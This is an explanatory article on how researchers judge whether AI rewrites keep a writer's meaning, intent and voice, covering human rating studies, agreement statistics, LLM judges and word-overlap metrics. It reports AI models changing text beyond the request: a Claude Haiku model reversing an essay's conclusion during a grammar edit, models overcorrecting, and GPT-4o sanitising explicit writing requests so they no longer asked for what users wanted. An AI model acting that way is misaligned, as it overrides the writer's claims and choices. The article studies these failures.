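# Preserving meaning, intent and voice when AI rewrites a person's text

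## What a rewrite should keep and what it may change

In AI rewriting, a person gives a language model a draft they have written (the source) and an instruction such as "fix the grammar" or "make this sound more professional". The model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on large quantities of it, returns a new version (the rewrite).

Large language models (LLMs) have over a billion weekly users, who turn to them most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). In a study of ChatGPT messages summarised by the United Nations University (UNU), two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied, counting translation and critique as well as editing.

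People who ask an AI to rewrite their text mostly want it improved while keeping their claims, position and voice. It is hard to check whether a rewrite does this, partly because one text can have many acceptable rewrites. *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a Google model built for rewriting, shows one paragraph about feeding children rewritten under two instructions. The first was to make the paragraph easy to understand, and the rewrite changes "children" to "kids" and uses plainer sentences. The second was to summarize it, and the rewrite reduces the paragraph to one sentence and drops nearly every example. That loss is acceptable in a summary. But the easier version also lists fruits among the five food groups, although the source never mentions fruit and the instruction didn't call for adding it.

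### Meaning, intent and voice

Suppose someone sends this comment to the local council:

> I'm not sure the new bus lane help everyone, but my mum gets to work quicker so I'd keep it for now.

Here are three rewrites of it.

- Rewrite A: I'm not sure the new bus lane helps everyone, but my mum gets to work quicker, so I'd keep it for now.
- Rewrite B: I am not certain that the new bus lane benefits everyone; however, my mother reaches work more quickly, and I would therefore retain it for the present.
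- Rewrite C: I'm sure the new bus lane help everyone, but my mum gets to work quicker so I'd keep it for now.

Rewrite A corrects the verb and adds a comma. Rewrite B keeps the claims and restates them in formal prose. Rewrite C deletes "not" and leaves the grammatical mistake uncorrected.

The meaning of a text is the set of claims it makes, including how they relate to each other. The comment makes three claims: the writer doubts that the lane helps everyone, the writer's mother gets to work quicker, and for that reason the writer would keep the lane for now. Content preservation is how far a rewrite keeps those claims, apart from the changes the person asked for. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) includes this exception in its definition, which requires a rewrite to preserve only the content outside the requested change.

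Intent is what the author wants the text to do. It includes the author's stance (the position for or against something, and how strongly the author holds it) and the effect the author hopes to have on a reader. The bus-lane writer is mildly and provisionally in favour, and conveys this mainly with "I'm not sure" and "for now". Research on revision uses the similar term "edit intention" differently. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) defines it as the editor's goal in making one particular edit, such as correcting a spelling or adding a citation.

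Voice consists of the habits of wording, rhythm and self-reference that make a text recognisably its author's. Matsuda (2011), in *Voice in Digital Discourse*, defines it more plainly as "the quality that makes impersonation or 'mimicking' possible". Someone impersonating the comment's writer would copy "mum", "quicker", the contractions and the loose "so". Matsuda also holds that voice matters in academic and professional writing as well as personal writing, and that it depends partly on how readers interpret these features. On that view, even the missing "s" in "help" is hard to classify. It is an error in standard English, but some dialects leave the ending off, and if the writer speaks one of them, even Rewrite A removes part of their voice.

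To study voice in experiments, researchers need something they can count. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) treats voice as variation across 13 markers, including contractions, first-person pronouns and sentence length. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tests whether software can still pick the author out of a group after a model has rewritten the text. Malik and Awan say explicitly that this differs from asking whether people who know the writer would recognise the writing.

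A rewrite can lose meaning, intent or voice while keeping the other two. Rewrite B loses the voice but keeps the claims and the cautious support. Changing "my mum" to "my dad" in the source would damage only the meaning, because the comment would support the same cause in the same voice but contain a false fact. Swapping the halves of the sentence would change the intent: "My mum gets to work quicker so I'd keep the new bus lane for now, but I'm not sure it help everyone." All the claims and nearly all the words are still there, but the comment now ends on the doubt, so a councillor sorting responses into supporters and objectors might well file it differently.

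Rewrite C damages both meaning and intent. It reverses a claim and turns hesitant support into confident support. It still sounds exactly like the writer, except for a "but" that no longer contrasts with anything.

### Permitted and unwanted change

A model that returned the source unchanged would preserve meaning, intent and voice perfectly, but it would be useless because errors such as a wrong verb would remain. Every improvement changes something, so a metric that measures only the amount of change will give its best score to a model that does nothing.

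Such a measure also puts the bus-lane rewrites in the wrong order. Rewrites A and C each change one of the source's 22 words, so a count of changed words gives the correction and the reversal the same score, and if the count includes punctuation, C ranks first. Rewrite B replaces or drops 12 words and ranks last, although it is just what a person who wanted formal prose would have hoped for. A useful measure has to distinguish the changes the person permitted from those they did not want.

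Shu and colleagues had to deal with the do-nothing problem when they built their training data. They used software to detect claims that a rewrite had added or lost, and discarded the examples they could not repair. A copy of the source passes that check without effort, so they also discarded pairs in which source and rewrite differed suspiciously little. (How to score a copy fairly is a question for later.)

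Pauli and colleagues make the same complaint about similarity measures in general. A score that compares only the source and the rewrite leaves out the request, so it falls as the style shifts further, whether or not the content has suffered. One of their test items asks for a more positive version of a headline about the President of China having lunch with the Brazilian President. The first output has two great presidents strengthening important ties over lunch. The second has the President of China enjoying lunches with the Brazilian first lady, which is closer to the original wording but gets the guest wrong. The first output also adds important ties that the headline doesn't mention, which is tolerable only because the request was for a positive spin.

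Researchers have long sorted edits into those that preserve meaning and those that change it, a distinction that Lan and colleagues trace back to Faigley and Witte's 1981 work on composition. But the schemes disagree about which edits belong in each group, so a rewriting model can't simply make the first kind and avoid the second. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) sorted 4,018 edits into those that change meaning and those that don't, and split the latter into fluency, clarity, coherence and style. *CoEdIT* (2023) used this scheme to train an editing model and counted simplification as a clarity edit, which means it preserves meaning. In the typical scheme that Lan and colleagues describe, however, simplification changes meaning.

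Papers also classify formality differently. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) describes clarity edits as those that make a text more formal, concise and readable. *CoEdIT* puts formality under style, and lets style edits change the meaning somewhat as long as they add no new information. So there is no settled answer on whether turning the bus-lane comment into Rewrite B is a clarity edit or a style edit, or on how much the edit may change the meaning.

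### How the instruction sets the limits

The instruction "Fix the grammar" permits the fewest changes. Rewrite A follows it correctly, Rewrite B changes more than it allows, and Rewrite C both leaves the error and changes a claim. Specialists call this task minimal-edit correction, as opposed to fluency correction, which allows a good deal of rephrasing to make a text sound native.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, found that models told simply to fix the errors also rewrote phrases that had nothing wrong with them. They then tried a stricter prompt: "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase." This made one of the three strongest models they tested more restrained, but it also left many more errors uncorrected. The share of the model's edits that matched human annotators' corrections rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, while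 the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made fell from 51.1% to 30.7%.

If the person asks the AI to "make this formal", Rewrite B is right and Rewrite A falls short, because the request now calls for removing "mum" and the contractions. It doesn't permit changing the claims, so "The bus lane benefits the community and should remain" would be formal but still a bad rewrite. Rewrite C is also wrong here, and it is hard to think of an ordinary request for help with wording that would justify it.

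"Improve this" is the difficult request because it doesn't specify what should get better. Real requests are often this bare. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a student who typed "Make this sentence better" before a sentence about shooting hoops in the local park. Students often send a long series of such prompts while revising a single passage, and they state some of their limits only after they dislike a result, as in "dont say improved, make it like worked or somethin better". Other requests carry more information. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) groups everyday requests by motive, and a request to match the style of a particular conference gives the model a target, unlike a request to make a paragraph flow more naturally.

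When the instruction is vague, the model needs a default, and Anthropic has published one for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says that a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, and that substantive edits to the content would read the request too liberally. In the bus lane example, this would allow Rewrite A and perhaps some further smoothing. Rewrite B is doubtful because, although it leaves the content alone, it changes everything else fairly radically. The document sets out an aim and doesn't establish how far Claude meets it.

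The exact wording of a prompt also determines what an experiment can show. van Nuenen gave three models 300 personal stories with three different prompts. The first was "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning." The second asked for improvement that preserved the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third asked only for a rewrite. Only the first prompt mentions meaning and only the second mentions voice, so a model could remove every contraction and still follow the first.

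Malik and Awan varied the instruction in a similar way, using a small open model for most of the rewriting. A program that uses patterns of characters and words to identify authors picked the right one from 50 bloggers for 81% of the original blog posts. Its accuracy fell by 5 percentage points when the model was told to correct grammar and spelling, and by 38.5 points when the model was told to rewrite for clarity and professionalism. The larger drop may not be a failure by the model, because asking for professional prose means asking to sound less like a blogger.

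Some changes fall outside any reasonable reading of the instruction. Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce the end of a student essay on self-driving cars, which argues that the perks do not outweigh the cons and concludes that "perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model, instructed to edit for grammar, dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason. In its version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, yet America is still not ready. This is a real example of Rewrite C. The experiment also gave the models an expert's comments on each essay, which could invite more than grammatical repairs, but it seems unlikely that an expert asked for a conclusion that conflicts with its own premise.

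### Terms from machine learning and statistics

Reading thousands of rewrites is slow and people disagree about them, so much of the evidence consists of statistics computed by software.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. The rewrites in van Nuenen's experiment averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 against their sources, depending on the model, while random pairs of texts averaged 0.22. Scores like these show that a rewrite is still about the same things, but they are weaker evidence that each claim is intact, since removing a "not" can reverse a claim without changing the topic.

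One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Rewrite B entails that the writer's mother gets to work quicker. Rewrite C contradicts the claim that the writer has doubts, so it does not entail it. Checks usually test entailment in both directions. A rewrite has probably added something if the source does not entail it, and has probably lost something if it does not entail the source.

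An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to rate texts in place of a human. Pauli and colleagues, for instance, gave a Llama 3 model the source, the requested style and the rewrite, and asked for a score on a five-point scale. Unlike cosine similarity, such a score can take the request into account.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no such pattern) to 1 (both always rise and fall together). Researchers use it to compare a metric's scores with human ratings. A high correlation means the metric ranks rewrites roughly as people would, at least for rewrites like those in the test. If the test includes nothing like Rewrite C, it won't reveal that a metric fails to detect a missing "not".

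Effect size measures how large a difference is. A common version, Cohen's d, divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values, so a d of 1 means the gap equals that spread. Across van Nuenen's 13 markers, the average size of the shift between source and rewrite was 0.60 for the mildest of the three models and 1.45 for the most drastic.

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large when there is no real difference. By convention, "rarely" means less than 5 times in 100. Even a trivial difference passes this test if enough texts are compared. Because a serious difference can fail it when there are too few texts, showing that two texts or systems are equivalent takes a different kind of test.

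## How people rate rewrites

Researchers usually check software scores against human ratings, so any weakness in the ratings carries over to the software. The ratings depend on decisions that look minor, such as the exact wording of a question or how flawed a rewrite can be and still earn the top mark.

### A rating study step by step

*AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name that rewrites a text in the style of another author. People who ask an AI to improve a draft have nearly the opposite goal, since they want to keep their own style. But the raters' task is much the same: they compare a rewrite with its source and decide whose writing it sounds like.

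The researchers took 50 sentences from English novels of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. AuthorMix and four other systems each rewrote every sentence, producing 250 rewrites. One of the four was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was prompted with samples of the target author's writing.

The raters came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and all were first-language English speakers living in the UK or the US. A session lasted about 25 minutes and contained 18 real items plus two attention checks, which catch people who answer without reading. After discarding unreliable responses the researchers had 55 participants, and three of them rated each rewrite. Every item came with three questions:

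1. "How well does the rewritten text preserve the meaning of the original?" The rater sees the source and the rewrite side by side and chooses between fully preserved (2 points), partially preserved (1) and substantially changed (0).
2. "Is the rewritten text fluent and grammatical?" The answer is yes (1) or no (0).
3. "Which author's style does the rewritten text more closely match?" The rater sees the rewrite next to five sentences by the source's author and five by the author whom the system was imitating, and has to pick one of the two.

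The samples in the third question are labelled only "Author A" and "Author B". The researchers assigned these labels at random, so a rater who always clicks on A favours neither side. The instructions tell raters to focus on word choice, sentence structure and punctuation, and to ignore the content.

The last step is to average the ratings. If three raters give a rewrite 2, 2 and 1 for meaning, its score is 1.67, and a system's score is the mean over its 50 rewrites. Averaging limits the effect of one careless rating, but it also hides disagreement. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same score as three ratings of 1.

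AuthorMix scored 1.61 for meaning and GPT-5.1 scored 1.51, while the other three systems scored between 0.99 and 1.27. On the style question, raters matched AuthorMix's rewrites to the target author 63% of the time and GPT-5.1's 40% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.1's rewrites therefore reminded raters more often of the original author. Someone who wanted to keep their own voice would count that as a success, and a study of voice preservation could ask the same question with the scoring reversed. It would also need a "neither" option, because a model asked to polish a draft may produce prose that sounds like neither author.

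### What a top score allows

Shu and colleagues used a similar scale in 2023 to evaluate RewriteLM, the Google rewriting model described earlier. Five language experts rated 80 examples from 0 to 2 on instruction success, content preservation, factuality, coherence and fluency. Content preservation covers what the rewrite lost, and factuality covers what it added or got wrong. AuthorMix's raters judged both with a single question about meaning. The experts also rated rewrites that people had written for the same instructions, which provides a baseline for the models' scores.

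| Rewriter | Content preservation | Instruction success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.949 | 1.833 | 1.990 |
| RewriteLM, with reinforcement learning | 1.835 | 1.648 | 2.000 |
| RewriteLM, without it | 1.777 | 1.641 | 2.000 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.775 | 1.478 | 1.975 |
| Alpaca 13B | 1.754 | 1.441 | 1.977 |
| Alpaca-PaLM 2 | 1.719 | 1.489 | 2.000 |

Alpaca was an early open model trained to follow instructions, and Alpaca-PaLM 2 is a Google model trained on the same instructions. All the ranked models are long out of date, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but the way the scores bunch together is still instructive.

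On content preservation, human rewrites earned 97% of the available points and the best model earned 92%. Human rewrites fell short of a perfect 2 by 0.051 on average, while the models fell short by 0.165 to 0.281, at least three times as much. If no rewrite scored 0, the best model missed the top score in about one rating in six, compared with about one in twenty for the human writers.

Even that probably understates the damage, because a rewrite can get a 2, the top score, after losing some of the meaning. Shu and colleagues told their raters to give a 2 to a rewrite with no omissions, and also to one that mostly matched the source although "one or two elements of the meaning have been lost". A 1 meant that roughly half the content was missing. Rewrite C of the bus-lane comment reversed only one of the three claims, so a rater could justify giving it a 2 for content preservation. Raters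 might penalize the reversal under the factuality question, but they could still give a 2 there if they thought the contradiction unimportant.

This is a ceiling effect. When most items get the highest available score, the scale can't separate the excellent from the good. Fluency is the most extreme case in the table. Three models score a perfect 2.000 and the human experts score 1.990, but that gap is no reason to conclude that Alpaca-PaLM 2 wrote better English than the experts did.

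Scores can crowd together at the top of a longer scale too. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained Phi Silica, a small Microsoft model, to rewrite text from presentation slides. An LLM judge, GPT-5-Chat, scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 for semantic similarity to its source. The trained Phi Silica averaged 4.92, and GPT-5-Chat's own rewrites averaged 4.94. Their total scores across all five of the judge's criteria were almost as close, at 22.09 and 22.33 out of 25.

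But when the same judge compared two rewrites of a slide directly, it chose GPT-5-Chat's in 64% of cases and Phi Silica's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The judge was comparing its own rewrites with another model's, so the 64% may be inflated. The contrast still suggests that direct comparison can reveal preferences that separate scores hide. It can't show how large those preferences are, because a slightly better rewrite and a far better one both count as one win.

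Some studies ask a more practical question. Benedict, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *WRAVAL*, an Amazon framework for testing writing assistants, had colleagues rate rewrites as follows:

- 0: this is not a rewrite
- 1: I can't use it
- 2: I would use it with minor changes
- 3: I can use it as it is

The scale includes a zero because models sometimes reply to a message instead of rewriting it. The scale is probably closer to what a user cares about than a semantic similarity score. It is less useful for finding out what went wrong, because a reversed claim and an irritating tone could both get a 1.

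### Whether raters agree

When a problem is rare, the share of rewrites that two people rate the same way is a misleading measure of their agreement.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read the same 50 rewrites and mark each one "preserved" or "changed". Each marks five as changed, but the two sets have only one rewrite in common.

| | Ben: preserved | Ben: changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: preserved** | 41 | 4 |
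| **Ana: changed** | 4 | 1 |

Ana and Ben gave the same answer for 42 of the 50 rewrites, or 84%. Each said that about a tenth of the rewrites changed the meaning, but they mostly chose different ones.

Nearly all of their agreement could be luck. If each of them had marked five rewrites at random, both would say "preserved" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rewrites and "changed" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% without reading a word. A statistic called kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds this:

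kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible answers, the estimate is twice the product of their shares, which here is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. AC1 is therefore (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. When one answer is very common, the estimate of chance agreement is high for kappa and low for AC1, so the same 50 pairs of answers are "barely better than guessing" by kappa and in "substantial agreement" by AC1.

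In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, four language-technology researchers compared scientific claims with AI rewrites of them, with the changed words highlighted and the type of rewriting request hidden. They judged that the rewrite kept the same meaning in 82% of 391 judgments. The rate was 90% for rewrites that only inserted one decorative word and 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers.

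Two people judged 109 of the claims and agreed on 78.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.71. The paper attributes the low kappa largely to the uneven split of answers, since 83% of these judgments were "preserved". It concludes that the annotators agree that changes are uncommon but disagree on which claims contain them.

The published percentages imply that both annotators found the meaning preserved in 79 claims, both found it changed in 7, and they split on 23. So at least one annotator saw a change in 30 claims, and both saw one in only 7 of those. That is better than chance, but intuitive labels like these can't support much confidence about any single rewrite. AC1 is reassuring about how often the annotators gave the same answer, but someone worried about their own text has more reason to look at the 7 out of 30.

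Annotators disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. One found a change of meaning in 4.7% of the claims they judged and another in 32.7%, though both had the same fairly precise written guidelines. Under these guidelines, an annotator who couldn't decide was to imagine checking the claim against evidence, and to mark it as changed if any possible evidence would support one version and not the other. By this test, "20.0001% better" and "approximately 20% better" both differ in meaning from "20% better".

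One worked example in the guidelines is harder to follow because it treats changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as a shift of tone that leaves the facts alone. If a method won on average but lost on a few datasets, those losses would be evidence against "consistently", but "arguably" might still fit. The edit also makes the claim much less firm, which changes its stance even if the facts stay the same. Agreement was lowest for rewrites in a more cautious tone (kappa = 0.09), though only 27 of those claims had two judgments.

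AuthorMix's raters also often disagreed. Thillainathan and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is interpreted much like kappa. It was 0.32 for meaning, 0.19 for fluency and 0.11 for style. On the style question, two raters gave the same answer 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Five sentences by each of two novelists may be too few for an untrained reader to judge style.

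Low agreement between raters matters less when comparing systems than when judging a single rewrite, because random differences between raters tend to cancel out over 50 sentences. AuthorMix's lead on meaning over three of the four other systems was statistically significant despite the alpha of 0.32.

Shu and colleagues report much higher agreement among their five experts, with a kappa of 0.781 for content preservation and 0.933 for coherence. Almost every coherence score was a 2, so the experts would have had to agree on nearly all of the few exceptions to reach a kappa that high. Their expertise may explain some of the agreement. A lenient guideline could also have raised agreement on content preservation, since raters who disagree about whether a small detail is missing can both give a 2.

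### Why ratings for meaning, fluency and style move together

Raters are supposed to answer each question separately, but one judgment can influence another. Sometimes the scores should move together. When TinyStyler, a rival to AuthorMix, rewrote a sentence in which a speaker says "I want to tell you something" and then "I want to tell you all", it produced "I wanted to tell you all, and tell you all" and kept repeating itself. The result is ungrammatical and omits part of what the speaker said, so a rater would be right to mark it down for both.

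A rater's overall like or dislike of a rewrite can influence every answer they give about it, which psychologists call the halo effect. If a rewrite is smooth and confident, the rater has little reason to compare it with the source and may miss a dropped "not". They may also give a clumsy rewrite a low score for meaning because it was tiring to read, even if it keeps every claim.

An example in Tadimeti and colleagues' paper shows how easily people can overlook a change in meaning when a rewrite is more polished. The source text, from a slide, is the list "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New". After training, Phi Silica rewrote it as "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade", and the researchers praise the more expressive vocabulary. But the list looks like codes for which parts can replace which. If so, "Old for New" means that an old part can replace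 a new one, and "Upgrade" means nearly the reverse. The untrained model's plainer rewrite, which the researchers present as weaker, kept "Old for New" unchanged.

Question order could add to the effect. AuthorMix's raters scored meaning before they were asked about fluency, but they had already read the rewrite, so its fluency could still have influenced that score. A low score for meaning could also have lowered the next two scores. The simplest test would be to reverse the questions for half of the raters and see whether the scores change.

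The wording of instructions can also help raters judge each quality separately. Shu and colleagues told their raters to judge content preservation regardless of style or writing quality, and to judge coherence by reading the rewrite without looking at the source. AuthorMix similarly told raters to ignore content in the style question. A rewrite that keeps all of its source's names and subject matter resembles the source author's other sentences in ways unrelated to style. That could be one reason GPT-5.1 did well on meaning but poorly at sounding like somebody else.

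A text's appearance may also influence how people rate it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) compared scientific abstracts with AI rewrites of them. The models used curved quotation marks and proper dashes where the stored originals had plain characters. Nakajima and Mizuno removed these differences for their software, but the two people who read the rewrites saw the models' typography. When a study shows a source and its rewrite together, such details can make one text look more professional or reveal which one the AI wrote.

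Still, raters in the AuthorMix study often gave the same system good marks on one measure and bad marks on another, despite any halo effect. ASTRAPOP, another of the rival systems, had the lowest score for meaning (0.99), yet raters found 79% of its rewrites fluent, slightly more than for GPT-5.1. TinyStyler came last for fluency by a wide margin but almost tied for first on style.

### Who can judge intent

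Raters can check whether a claim survived by comparing two texts. Intent is harder, because part of it never reaches the page.

In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite real users' chatbot prompts that had led to disappointing answers. They wanted to know whether clearer prompts would produce better answers and whether the rewrites still asked for what the user wanted. To judge the second, five of the researchers rated 100 rewrites on a three-point scale, with at least two rating each rewrite.

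The two raters' average score was 2.5 or 3 for 74% of the rewrites, 2 for 21%, and lower for 5%. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the rewrites overwhelmingly preserve intent. But an average of 2 could mean that both raters thought the intent "somewhat" preserved, or that one thought it fully preserved and the other thought it lost. The raters were also assessing their own system and knew which prompt was the rewrite.

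More seriously, the raters had no access to the people who wrote the prompts. Many of the prompts were too vague to rewrite without guessing, and the raters found that GPT-4o had made assumptions in 74 of the 100 cases. They considered the assumption "very" plausible in 65% of those, but without asking the user, a rater can do little more than judge plausibility. For example, GPT-4o assumed that one user had Excel 2016, which the user could easily have checked.

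Strangers notice gross failures. Most of the rewrites that scored low for intent were of writing requests with explicit or otherwise inappropriate content. The model had cleaned them up, often completely changing what the user was asking for. Smaller shifts are harder for strangers to judge. A rater who reads "I would therefore retain it for the present" in Rewrite B of the bus-lane comment can't know whether the writer wanted to sound like an ordinary bus passenger or more official.

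Authors know what they meant, so they are the natural judges of a rewrite. But they may be so pleased to see their thoughts in fluent prose that they overlook a change of emphasis. They may also read their intended meaning into the rewrite, much as people miss typing errors in their own work because they know what the sentence should say. Some authors are less easily impressed, like the student who told ChatGPT not to say "improved".

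Comparing what the author meant with what a stranger understands from the rewrite could avoid both problems. Before seeing any rewrite, the author writes down their position, how firmly they hold it and what they want the reader to do. A stranger then reads only the rewrite and answers the same questions about the author. For the bus lane, the author might write "mildly in favour, for now", while a stranger who reads Rewrite C would report confident support. This reveals the mismatch without the author having to ignore the rewrite's polish or the stranger having to guess what the author meant.

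Some studies couldn't ask the original writer to rate the rewrite, because no person wrote the source text. Benedict and colleagues use a language model to generate the messages that other models then rewrite, so a colleague who says "I can use this rewrite as is" is answering for a sender who doesn't exist. Such ratings may be good enough for comparing products, but they can't show whether a rewrite preserved anyone's intent.

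### Checking an LLM judge against people

Researchers often collect a small number of human ratings to calibrate an LLM judge. They adjust the judge's instructions, or choose a different model, until its scores resemble those of people. The judge then rates the remaining rewrites.

Human raters in the study by Tadimeti and colleagues accepted reordered sentences and substituted words but strongly penalised small changes of fact, shifts in implied intent and inferences that the source didn't support. The researchers then repeatedly revised the judge's scoring rules to reproduce this pattern on a set of rewrites that people had annotated. They don't report how often the finished judge agreed with people. Measuring agreement on the same set would overestimate it, because they had fitted the rules to those annotations, so a fair check needs ratings that weren't used in the revisions.

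Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. Benedict and colleagues gave identical prompts to two Anthropic models from 2024 and found that one was much stricter than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the spacing around emojis and treated "good morning" and "Hey" as different in meaning. The older Claude 3 Sonnet was more lenient, and its ratings were closer to the standards of Amazon's product and quality teams. So a score of 90 from one judge isn't comparable with a 90 from another. A judge described as "aligned with humans" is aligned with particular humans, and people who care about the difference between the two greetings might have preferred the stricter model.

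Benedict and colleagues found that their judge agreed well with people overall, but it often missed cases where a model had answered a message instead of rewriting it, so they added a separate judge for that fault. To prevent bias, they also advise using a judge that neither generated the test data nor produced the rewrites. Tadimeti and colleagues instead used GPT-5-Chat to write the training examples, to produce rewrites for comparison with Phi Silica's, and to judge the comparison.

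Sarkar and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare a chatbot's answer to the original prompt with its answer to the rewritten one, on a five-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". As a check, human raters did the same for 100 conversations. GPT-4o's ratings were at one of the two extremes in 82% of cases and were never a tie. The averaged human ratings were at the extremes in only 12% of cases and exactly in the middle in 23%.

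To measure agreement, the researchers dropped the conversations with a middling human score and reduced the rest to win or loss. Krippendorff's alpha was then 0.61, which they describe as moderate. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o could identify the answer people preferred when they had a preference. It doesn't explain how GPT-4o picked a winner in every one of the 23 dropped conversations. Some of these may not have been ties, since the scores of two raters who preferred opposite answers would also average to the middle of the scale.

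High agreement with human judgments about meaning can be misleading, because most of those judgments are "preserved". For the 109 scientific claims that two annotators judged, a judge that always answered "preserved" without reading anything would match 83% of the human judgments, while the annotators matched each other on only 79% of the claims. Its AC1 would be about 0.80, also better than theirs. Its kappa would be roughly zero, which would reveal the problem, but a researcher who looked only at percentage agreement could easily mistake this judge for an excellent one. A safer test includes plenty of rewrites with known damage, such as deleted "not"s and swapped names, and counts how many of them the judge catches.

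## How software scores preserved meaning

A metric for content preservation is a program that compares a rewrite with another text, usually the source, and returns a number. Some studies instead use a reference, a rewrite that a person produced for the same instruction, but someone polishing an email has no reference.

### Word overlap

*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (Lai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 45 papers on style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in a different style. BLEU, a 2002 metric for grading machine translations, was by far the most popular measure of content preservation.

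BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it computes the share of the rewrite's n-grams that also occur in the source. It then combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty stops a very short rewrite from scoring well. It is 1 if the rewrite is at least as long as the source, and otherwise e^(1 − source length ÷ rewrite length). The score runs from 0 to 1, and an exact copy gets 1.

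The table applies this to the bus-lane comment, ignoring punctuation and counting each contraction as one word: "I'm not sure the new bus lane help everyone, but my mum gets to work quicker so I'd keep it for now."

| | A: grammar corrected | B: made formal | C: "not" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 21 of 22 | 10 of 27 | 21 of 21 |
| Two-word runs shared | 19 of 21 | 4 of 26 | 19 of 20 |
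| Three-word runs shared | 17 of 20 | 2 of 25 | 18 of 19 |
| Four-word runs shared | 15 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 17 of 18 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| **BLEU** | **0.87** | **0.12** | **0.92** |

Rewrite C gets the best score even though it reverses the writer's doubt. BLEU counts "not" as one word among 22 and gives it no more weight than "lane". Every word left in C comes from the source, and the deletion creates only one new run of each length. Rewrite B keeps the doubt as "not certain", but "certain" isn't in the source, and "mother" gets no credit for matching "mum". Even the correction in Rewrite A lowers the score more than C's reversal does, because "helps" falls in the middle of a clause and breaks up more of the longer runs.

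Other measures calculate overlap differently. METEOR gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of the same word, which would raise Rewrite B's score but wouldn't reveal the missing "not". *PersonaFactory* (2026), which describes a system for rewriting chatbot prompts in the style of invented users, measures the share of the source's words that survive, ignoring words of one or two letters. If contractions are ignored too, Rewrites A and C both keep 15 of 16 words and B keeps 8. *PersonaFactory* also measures how many characters have to change, as a share of the longer text. On that measure A scores better than C, with 2% changed against 4%, but only because "not" and its space have more characters than an "s" and a comma.

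Reversals score well in real datasets too. One task that researchers call style transfer is flipping the sentiment of a review, so that "i like this screen" becomes "i hate this screen". Lai and colleagues found that flipped sentences had more word overlap with their sources than paraphrases did.

Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, tried to separate the requested change from the rest of the text. They trained a simple classifier on Yelp reviews to find the words that most strongly signal praise or complaint, such as "refreshing" and "horrible". They then replaced those words with a placeholder in both the original and the rewrite, and compared what remained. With the placeholders in, "the girls up front incompetent" and "the girls up front are amazing" differ only by the word "are".

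Masking made the task easier for human raters as well. Their agreement on content preservation, corrected for chance, rose from 0.17 to 0.30. But masking needs a list of words that carry the style, and there is no such list for a request like "improve this". Even with a list, Mir and colleagues point out that context can change a word's role. For example, "dog" is neutral in "a man with a dog" but an insult in "that man is a dog".

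### Embeddings

Embedding metrics can give "mother" credit for "mum", because words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The simplest version turns each text into one embedding and computes the cosine similarity of the two. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

If the embeddings were only two numbers long, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

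BERTScore works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets its own embedding, which also depends on the words around it. The program pairs every token in the rewrite with the most similar token in the source and averages the similarities to get the precision. It then does the same from source to rewrite to get the recall, and combines the two:

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

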